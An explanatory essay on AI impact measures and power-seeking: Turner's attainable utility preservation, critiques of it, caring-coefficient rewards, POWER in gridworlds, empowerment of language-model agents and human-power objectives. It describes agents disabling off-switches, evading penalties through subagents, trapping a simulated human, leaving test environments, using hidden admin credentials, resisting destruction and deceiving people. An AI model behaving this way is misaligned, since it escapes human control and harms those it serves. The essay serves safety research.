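Turner made three more changes. Suppose new wheels are lying next to the factory robot, which is 8 steps from point B. Fitting them takes one step and cuts the journey from 8 steps to 4, so the best plan takes 5 steps. With γ = 0.9, its value is γ^5, or 0.590.

The first change is to ignore immediate reward. If a robot earns 0.1 for wiping a bench and nothing else changes, the formula above penalises it for earning that reward. Turner compares V*(s′), the value the agent could attain after the action, with V*(s″), the value it could attain after waiting. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to gain as much reward as it can in a single step.

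Turner next changes the scale. He thought an agent could go from 50% to 90% of the maximum attainable utility by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 90% to 99% would probably involve taking power away from people. The second gain is smaller in absolute terms, and dividing by Q*(s,∅) shrinks it further as the agent becomes more powerful. So he instead divides by V*(s) − Q*(s,∅), which is what the agent loses by waiting one step. If this is 0, waiting is optimal and the agent waits.

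Finally, he penalises only increases. There are no longer any auxiliary goals to preserve, and a mild policy often leaves the agent less able to maximise R than the best policy would. The final formula is:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0) ÷ (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

The table gives the robot's penalty at each stage, before multiplying by λ.

| Version of the penalty | Fitting the wheels | Stepping away from B and the wheels |
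|---|---|---|
| Primary reward replaces the auxiliary goals | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Immediate reward no longer counts | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| Cost of inaction becomes the denominator | 1.111 | 1.000 |
| Only increases count | 1.111 | 0 |

With γ = 0.996, the first two versions would give a penalty of only about 0.004 for fitting the wheels, while the last two would give 1.004. The new denominator therefore keeps the penalty from almost vanishing in a one-step comparison, which happened when AUP disabled the off-switch.

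Turner admitted that the denominator was the one choice that didn't follow directly from his idea. A commenter suggested that an agent could exploit it, because when the best available action is extremely good, the denominator is large and a moderately good action incurs only a small penalty. For example, an agent could give up its chance of colonising distant galaxies to reduce the penalty for gaining control of our own. Turner replied that bounding the reward might prevent this, and that researchers could test for some of these incentives.

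Turner again expected designers to lower λ gradually. This avoids catastrophe if every catastrophic plan gets a much larger penalty than the reasonable plans designers want, for example ten times as large, so the final formula has to produce that gap.

### One check in the shutdown level

Turner reported one check, in Correction, the small level with the off-switch. The original model-free agent, which used random auxiliary goals, disabled the switch and completed the level when λ was at most 1. With the final formula, the agent did both only when λ was at most 0.125.

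This is an improvement, but it may have little to do with power. Under the final formula, the penalty for each step along the best route is about λ, so eight such steps at λ = 0.125 would cancel the whole reward of 1. The threshold may therefore reflect the length of the route more than the advantage of avoiding shutdown. An agent that never moves would also pass the test. Turner left open whether the formula would produce useful, mild behaviour in richer environments.

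### Agents with perfect beliefs

Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, objected that an optimal agent in a deterministic world never becomes "more able" to reach its own goal. The agent's attainable utility already includes everything it will gain by following its best plan.

The example of the wheels shows why. If the robot doesn't know about the wheels, fitting them raises its attainable utility from 0.430 to 0.656. If it does know about them, its attainable utility is already 0.590, and fitting them raises this to 0.656 only because the robot is one step closer to its reward. Similarly, if an agent's best plan includes taking over a power station, its attainable utility includes the station's value before the agent starts.

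Shah worked out what the final formula does in this case, assuming that reward depends only on the state. If action a is optimal, then:

V*(s) = R(s) + γV*(s′)

Q*(s,∅) = R(s) + γV*(s″)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the denominator of the penalty is γ times the numerator. The penalty therefore subtracts λ/γ from the reward for every optimal step that beats waiting. It subtracts as much for ten steps of carrying a box as for ten steps of taking over a power station, if each is the best way to earn reward.

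Shah concluded that the total penalty grows without limit, so the agent could never switch permanently to the optimal policy, whatever its task. But his sum doesn't discount later penalties. If we discount them as we discount rewards, the total is finite, and the agent will follow the optimal policy forever if doing so earns, on average, over λ/γ more per step than waiting. His main point still holds with discounting, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the optimal policy gains power.

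He then considered whether the unusual denominator was to blame. Suppose we replace it with a constant, waiting leaves the state exactly as it is, and the agent never does anything worse than waiting. The penalties for successive steps then partly cancel, and the agent in effect receives this reward in each state:

R(s) − k × V*(s)

Here k is a constant that increases with λ. The agent loses reward in proportion to how good its state's prospects are. Shah thought this resembled satisficing (accepting any option that is good enough) or quantilising (choosing at random from a top fraction of options, such as the best 10%). He preferred those methods because they are simpler and easier to understand.

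Auxiliary goals avoid part of this problem. A robot that carries a box isn't following the best plan for reaching the dock or arranging flowers, so its attainable utilities for those goals change. Shah considered these changes a good proxy for power that fails only in very strange circumstances or when an agent deliberately looks for ways around it. He wrote that without auxiliary goals, the instruction becomes "optimize for R, but don't optimize for long-term R".

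A designer could still compare the agent's prospects with those it would have under a less capable course of action, such as waiting many steps before acting optimally. This would reveal large gains even if the agent had foreseen them. But Shah expected the results to depend heavily on the environment, because the comparison makes no use of what the agent understands about the world.

### Opportunities that are easy to exploit

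Turner replied that Shah's argument applies to the formal definition but not to the intuitive idea of power. In his view, power concerns the opportunities in a situation that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. If an agent acquires a lot of money, people would say that it has gained power, even if the agent predicted every step.

In a June 2020 talk under his forum name, TurnTrout illustrated this with a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. This person may still count as powerful by average optimal value, because some strange sequence of twitches might incapacitate everyone who sees it. No human could find that sequence, so he proposed asking how well a human-level learning algorithm could achieve various goals from the same position. Like suboptimal POWER, this replaces the best possible policy with one a particular mind could find.

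Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether an agent that is locked in a box but can think of a good escape plan already has the power it would gain by escaping. TurnTrout called this "the big issue" with using optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect to gain power, but one that thought escape was too hard would gain power if someone unexpectedly let it out.

Another questioner, Ben Pace, asked how to tell which plans a human could find. TurnTrout suggested limiting how much information the algorithm receives or how long it may search, but he had no clean answer. A measure based on easily exploitable opportunities could register the money and the power station, but someone would first have to model what a human-level mind can discover, which is the main drawback of TurnTrout's reply to Shah.

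Shah argued that if an intuitive idea is enough, then "be nice", "follow norms" and "do what I mean" also solve the problem in principle. Turner said that his idea needs no information about human values in particular. Shah replied that those other ideas need some knowledge of humans, but so does penalising power as humans perceive it. He added that people hope to define power without mentioning humans, but his original objection would apply to such a definition. After a private discussion, Turner clarified that he was defending only the concept, which should make people just slightly more optimistic about finding an implementation that works for superintelligent systems.

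Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether the concept is clear. Turner imagined telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this instruction makes sense only because Turner had listed what was forbidden. He didn't know whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to steel that causes fewer defects. It is even less clear what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner still thought there was a natural idea here but didn't address these cases.

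### Side effects and useful work

Krakovna criticised the proposal in comments on the same post. She argued that random goals have a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about, but that the agent's reward function is usually not a good approximation of what people want. If it were, designers wouldn't need an impact measure. The new version therefore can't prevent side effects even in principle. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the factory robot's ability to deliver boxes, and even if it did, the final formula ignores losses.

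Turner agreed that the new version would do badly in SafeLife and called it "wildly inappropriate" for such problems. In SafeLife, people can affect the level only through the agent, so preserving its abilities also preserves theirs. He had designed the new version for superintelligent agents that share a world with people and might take power from them. He expected such an agent to avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble.

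Even then, Krakovna doubted that power-seeking was the main danger. Suppose an AI system designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The system would incur no penalty for causing a pandemic, because a pandemic wouldn't help it design more viruses. But it would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at its job. This seems a strong objection to relying on the new version alone, because the accident requires no attempt to gain power.

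She also shared Shah's view that the new version is a poor proxy for power, and suspected that it sets the task and the penalty directly against each other. Depending on λ, the agent might either do nothing or just maximise its reward. She suggested an environment with three possible results:

- The agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.
- The agent puts a strawberry on a plate and takes over the world.
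- The agent does nothing.

A useful penalty should produce the first result for some value of λ, instead of switching straight from the second to the third. The shutdown level can't test this because the agent has no safe way to complete its task there. Turner disputed Krakovna's statement that nobody had validated the new version, but accepted that nobody had done so thoroughly. He also accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he wanted.

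One later test supports Krakovna's prediction about side effects. At a NeurIPS reviewer's suggestion, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used the primary reward as the auxiliary goal in SafeLife. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as PPO, which had no penalty. The researchers explained that changes in how much primary reward the agent could attain did not correlate with side effects. However, this tested only the basic substitution, and SafeLife doesn't measure the kind of power-seeking Turner wanted to prevent. No later study seems to have tried the final formula in a larger environment or run the strawberry test.

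### The problem of waiting

Turner first thought that replacing the auxiliary set with the agent's own goal would defeat subagents. To avoid the penalty, a subagent would have to keep the agent's attainable primary reward the same whether the agent acted or waited, and he thought this would stop the agent from doing better at its own goal. A commenter pointed out that the subagent could make all the agent's actions irrelevant and then pursue the goal itself. The agent would then get the same excellent result whether it acted or waited.

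Armstrong described how the agent could also avoid a penalty while building the subagent, a problem that a forum user called Ofer had noticed first. Suppose construction takes 5 turns. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent spends turn 6 restraining the agent and starts on the task in turn 7. If the agent pauses for one turn and finishes in turn 6, the subagent skips the restraint and still starts in turn 7. Pausing doesn't delay the task, so continuing to build doesn't increase the agent's ability to attain its goal compared with waiting, and the agent receives no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the agent can wait forever without a penalty, as it could with auxiliary goals.

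(The trick needs some other action to be slightly better than building. Otherwise waiting would be optimal, the denominator would be 0, and Turner's rule would make the agent wait.)

Turner replied that people had often said a problem doomed AUP when it turned out to be a design choice he could fix, so he would be surprised if this one were fatal. Armstrong responded that he had often found ways to break impact measures that people said would work, so he would be surprised if this one worked. Turner later thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution.

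He originally wrote that the choice of no-op, the action that counts as doing nothing, didn't need much care, and that even a randomly selected action would probably work as long as it didn't systematically help the agent. By his AXRP interview (2021), he wanted to understand what makes a good no-op. In some environments, every move closes off options and there is no way to do nothing. He suggested that a good default keeps the agent able to pursue whatever goal people give it later. In small levels, maximising POWER might serve as that default, but in the real world this would mean accumulating resources.

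In another AXRP interview (2021), Krakovna suggested comparing the agent with inaction from the start of its task and resetting the comparison once the task is finished. The agent would then have a reason to clean up after itself but not to undo the benefits of its work. She called this "a bit hacky" and considered the choice of baseline an open problem.

At the end of his 2020 series of posts, Turner gave a 65% probability that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalising gains in other attainable utilities. He gave a 25% probability that a simple formula exists that would prevent catastrophe. He told AXRP that even a correct formula might not be enough. If designers could set how much impact an AI system may have, competition would push them to allow a little more, and one developer who went too far could cause a disaster. In their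 2022 work on side effects, Turner and colleagues returned to a range of possible future tasks.

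## Measuring what other people can still attain

Every penalty described so far depends on what the agent could attain, but an action can stop someone else from reaching their goals and leave the agent's own abilities unchanged. Suppose the factory robot has to put down a crate near a staircase. The robot runs on wheels and never uses the stairs, but a worker uses them every day, and the crate is too heavy for her to move. As before, each goal gives a reward of 1 on completion, and γ = 0.9.

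| Who | Goal | Crate beside the stairs | Crate across the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Box at point B (8 steps) | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Robot | Charging dock (6 steps) | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Worker | Front door (4 steps) | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Worker | Office upstairs (10 steps) | 0.349 | 0 |
| Worker | First-aid room upstairs (12 steps) | 0.282 | 0 |

Blocking the stairs with the crate roughly halves the worker's average attainable utility, from 0.429 to 0.219, but doesn't affect the robot's. AUP therefore gives the same penalty whether or not the crate blocks the stairs, and if blocking them saves the robot a step, the robot will do so. Adding "clear stairs" to the auxiliary goals would hardly help, because the robot could still move the crate at any time.

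An agent can have a reason to harm people even when it gains no power by doing so. The robot blocks the stairs only to save a step, and a health assistant that loses reward whenever its user is ill might let the user die, because a dead user can't be ill. Someone who accepts Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture can reply that a very capable agent would rarely have such reasons. But one death is not a catastrophe in Turner's sense, so designers would still have to prevent such cases even if the conjecture were true.

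The alternative is to measure what the worker can attain. This measure gives the same result whether the robot blocked the stairs itself or built a subagent to do it.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves behind

In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues give an agent extra reward at the end of its task, depending on how well others can do in the situation it leaves behind. The reward for its last step is:

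r_value(s,a,s′) = α₁ × r₁(s,a,s′) + γ × α₂ × (the sum over all V of P(V) × V(s′))

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task, and s′ is the state in which it stops. At each earlier step, the agent receives only α₁ × r₁. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, determine how much the agent considers itself and others.

Each V is a value function, which gives the reward someone can expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The functions can belong to different people or represent different goals one person might have, so the agent doesn't need to know how many people there are. They also don't have to be optimal value functions. If the worker doesn't know about a second staircase, her value function can reflect that, just as suboptimal POWER reflected what an agent knew.

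If the functions in the sum represent one person's possible goals, the sum has the same form as Kreps's value of a menu. If they represent the actual goals of several people, the sum measures how well those people will probably do, which in Barry's terms includes their luck.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid inspired by Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1. In the first experiment, the second agent enters after the first has left. With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can't finish. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returns the key before leaving. With a large α₂, it also carries extra materials to the factory and leaves the key near the second agent's entrance. The agents' combined reward was highest for an intermediate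 α₂, because with a large α₂ the first agent did work that the second could have done in the same number of steps or fewer.

In another experiment, both agents act at the same time and the second follows a fixed routine. It loses 100 if it can't finish. The table shows the results with α₁ = 1.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
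| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so it is worthwhile once the weight α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first leaves the first worse off by 8 and the second better off by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ exceeds 1. A penalty on changes in the first agent's own abilities would, if anything, discourage it from giving up the key.

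The results also depend on how the agent combines other people's values. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. If it maximises the others' average value, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it gets no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the others.

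The caring coefficients can also favour one person to the detriment of another. In another example, an agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 when somebody walks through it. If the first agent to walk to the exit gives this loss a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it also builds a fence, although it loses 50 by doing so, because the next walker would otherwise cause a weighted loss of 200. That walker then has to take the longer route.

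The method can discourage an agent from finishing, because its effects on others count only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward and some policy is sure to finish. They don't explain how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

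### When one agent's options cost another

An agent that gains options may leave another agent with fewer, even if their goals don't conflict. In 2022, Harris investigated this by calculating POWER for two agents that share a gridworld, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze these policies and trained the AI against them, assuming that powerful AI systems will learn much faster than people. Each agent's POWER is calculated from the reward it can expect from a given pair of positions, averaged over many pairs of goals.

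When the human and AI agents always had the same goal, their POWERs matched in every state. When their goals were unrelated, states that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. In a maze with 31 cells (961 pairs of positions), a short-sighted human agent had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI stood at a dead end. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

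At this stage the agents could pass through each other, so the AI couldn't block the human. The human's loss arises because every pair of positions has its own random reward, so each agent's reward depends on where the other stands. Suppose the human can move to either of two cells, and only the next step counts. If the AI has only one move, the human chooses the better of two rewards, which averages 0.667. If the AI also has two moves, the human must choose without knowing which the AI will make, and the average falls to 0.617. The AI's own average rises from 0.5 to 0.667.

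In this small case, the human loses only because the AI has become harder to predict. If the human's goals concerned only its own position, the AI's extra options would not hurt the human. The result therefore seems to depend partly on the kind of random goals Harris used, and it is weaker evidence that people and AI systems will compete over resources.

Harris then prohibited the agents from occupying the same cell. This made short-sighted agents' POWERs less opposed, because both agents lost options when they stood next to each other, but it made far-sighted agents' POWERs more opposed. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was especially low in those positions. This is a clearer case of one agent gaining at the other's expense.

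The advantage of trapping the human appeared fairly abruptly as Harris increased the discount factor. Someone who tested only short-sighted agents would have missed it and concluded that a rule against overlapping made the agents more compatible. Harris calls the findings anecdotal examples, chosen from hundreds of experiments. He also notes that in early tests, the results changed fairly strongly when the AI did not start out moving at random.

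### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment measures an agent's control without using any goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's next n actions and the state that results:

empowerment(s) = the maximum over all ways of choosing a of I(a; s′)

Here a is a sequence of n actions and s′ is the state n steps later. The original definition used what the agent observes later instead of the full state. The mutual information I is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the result.

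Suppose the worker is in a lift with four buttons, each of which takes her to a different floor. If she presses them equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, because log₂ 4 = 2. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons led to the same floor, her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If half her presses sent the lift to one of the four floors at random, she would reach the floor she wanted with probability 0.625, and her empowerment would fall to 0.45 bits.

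This calculation doesn't require anyone to choose or weigh goals, which avoids much of the difficulty with auxiliary sets, but it treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. Four identical storerooms on four floors give the worker as many bits as an office, a canteen, a first-aid room and an exit. The robot locked in a cupboard with a counter that has 1,000 settings would have 9.97 bits, slightly more than the 9.57 bits it has over a long horizon in a factory with 760 states. Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the opposite kind of example, a button that cuts off power to a million homes. Choosing whether to press it provides at most 1 bit.

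*Conservative Agency* objects that empowerment is too sensitive to how designers encode the actions. For example, a robot that can go to any of four rooms with one command has 2 bits of empowerment over one step. If it needs two yes-or-no commands to choose a room, it has at most 1 bit over one step, although it can still reach all four rooms. Its attainable utility for each room also changes, but only from 0.9 to 0.81 if γ = 0.9.

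In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well empowerment tracks ability in practice. They estimated it from records of language models acting in text games, on websites and with software tools. Their version uses the actions the agent tends to choose, instead of those that would maximise the information. In three of four groups of web tasks, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, the two were barely related, perhaps because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices. Across all the web tasks, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

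The measure failed when it counted irrelevant outcomes. The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit but had high empowerment because it left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its attempts. In a set of retail tasks that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

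The measure was better at detecting when an agent gained access to something. Song and colleagues hid the login details for an online shop's administration panel, and GPT-4o found and used them in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (Exact mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate.) This could help people notice an agent gaining power without having to list every way it might do so.

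### Human power as an objective

An assistant can also try to increase a person's control instead of its own. Ellis and colleagues trained coding assistants based on the idea that people have little influence over the future while they type predictable text. The assistant should therefore write the routine parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

The method takes a finished program, cuts it off at a random point and uses a language model to calculate how likely the rest of the text was. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, which was about 0.8 in the simulated tests. The training data were 4,138 programming problems, with solutions by another AI model in place of text written by people. With one of the assistants, a simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the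 strongest alternative.

Ellis and colleagues then tested an assistant with a much lower threshold, 1/16, on 18 people. They compared it with an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens (pieces of text) at a time.

| Result | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
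| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the participants' judgement of which assistant gave more relevant suggestions was not. The preference is good evidence that people like assistants that stop early, though all the tasks were competition-style problems. It is weaker evidence about power, because the method never calculates what the programmer could build, and predictability gives only a rough upper limit on how much control the next piece of text provides. The participants may simply have preferred fewer and shorter suggestions.

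Goals return in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Heitzig and Potham. They treat a goal as a set of situations that someone might want to bring about, and measure a person's power by how many goals she can attain and how reliably. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal she actually has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), their more theoretical follow-up, derives this formula from a list of axioms:

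power of person h in state s = log₂ (the sum over all goals g of C(s,g)^ζ)

C is the discounted probability that the person attains g, given how the robot expects her and everyone else to behave. The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If we ignore discounting, a lift that always goes where she sends it gives the worker 2 bits, the same as empowerment. If she could reach each floor only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1, so she would have 0 bits.

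C depends on what a person will actually manage to do, so having more options can reduce her power. Suppose a diner sometimes picks the wrong dish from a menu. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the dish she wants has a weight of e^β and every other dish has a weight of 1, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. Her power is greatest when the menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) dishes. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about 6 dishes, which give her 1.09 bits of power. A menu of 20 dishes gives her only 0.65 bits, although her empowerment, which is calculated as if she made no mistakes, would be 4.32 bits.

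The same reasoning leads the robot to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ = 0.99 for her goals. Her ability to get the result she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot should ask once.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) also tested the idea in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a human from part of the grid. The robot counted every open cell as a possible goal for the human. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, since the gridworld contained one simulated human and one obvious way to help. The 2026 paper has no experiments.

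A robot that increases human power may still resist being switched off. In the 2026 analysis, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It may also disable the pause button if it thinks they depend on it too much. AUP's penalty on gains was meant to prevent such resistance. Heitzig and Potham also accept that the robot could become much more powerful than the people it helps. For example, it might share all its research findings but be the only one able to understand some of them.

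### What the robot has to know about people

All of these measures of human power require a model of how people make decisions. If the robot's model sets the diner's β at 3 when it is really 2, the robot will offer her about 19 dishes and leave her with 0.69 bits instead of 1.09. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could also produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, which would let the robot calculate that it was empowering people when it wasn't. AUP needs a model of the environment for its rollouts, but it doesn't need to predict what someone would do under each of a thousand goals.

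Designers also have to weigh one person's power against another's. An assistant that increases only its user's power might move the crate away from her stairs and leave it in front of someone else's door. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power in a way that gives priority to those who have least:

aggregate power = −log₂ (the sum over all people h of 2^(−ξ × power of h))

A higher ξ (xi) gives stronger protection to the least powerful. The table uses ξ = 1.

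| First person's power | Second person's power | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |
| 1 bit | 100 bits | Just under 1.00 |

No increase in the second person's power can make up for leaving the first with 1 bit instead of 2. Heitzig and Potham defend this strong aversion to inequality on the grounds of minimal individual rights, but accept that it may seem extreme. Measuring power in bits avoids the problem that different people's rewards have different scales, but only if the designers describe everyone's possible goals in equal detail. Listing twice as many goals for one person, all equally attainable, would give them an extra bit.

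The formula's result also depends on who is on the list. Two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1. If one of them dies and stays on the list with 0 bits, the aggregate falls to −0.32. If the robot removes the dead person from the list, it rises to 2. The birth of a third person with 2 bits would lower it from 1 to 0.42. Heitzig and Potham expect problems about population ethics and who counts as human when the method is applied on a large scale, but such problems can arise with only two people.

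A robot could also increase people's measured power by deceiving them. For example, workers might cooperate only if each believes that the others will. The robot might then tell them that everyone else will cooperate, even if this is false, because they could all attain more by cooperating. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the difference between what people believe about each other and how they behave. This would discourage that lie, but it doesn't address attempts to change what people want.

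Suppose a system persuades the worker to give up her plan to become an engineer and spend her evenings watching videos. She could still become an engineer if she wanted to, so her attainable utility for that goal may be the same as before. A measure that treats all her possible goals alike would then show no change. This is partly correct, since she has kept her abilities, but the system has exercised power over her. Lukes argues that shaping what people want is itself a form of power. Empowerment has a similar gap, since it doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence over what others believe and decide, as Song and colleagues note.

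Some influence on preferences would affect the measures, though ordinary persuasion may not. If the videos were so addictive that the worker could no longer make herself study, an accurate model of her behaviour would give her a lower chance of becoming an engineer.

Ignoring a person's actual goals at least gives the robot no reason to change them. It could gain a reason if designers had it learn what people want so that it could be more helpful. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to the goals a person probably has and updating these weights over time. A robot that expected such updates could increase the person's measured power by persuading her to want things that are easier to get.
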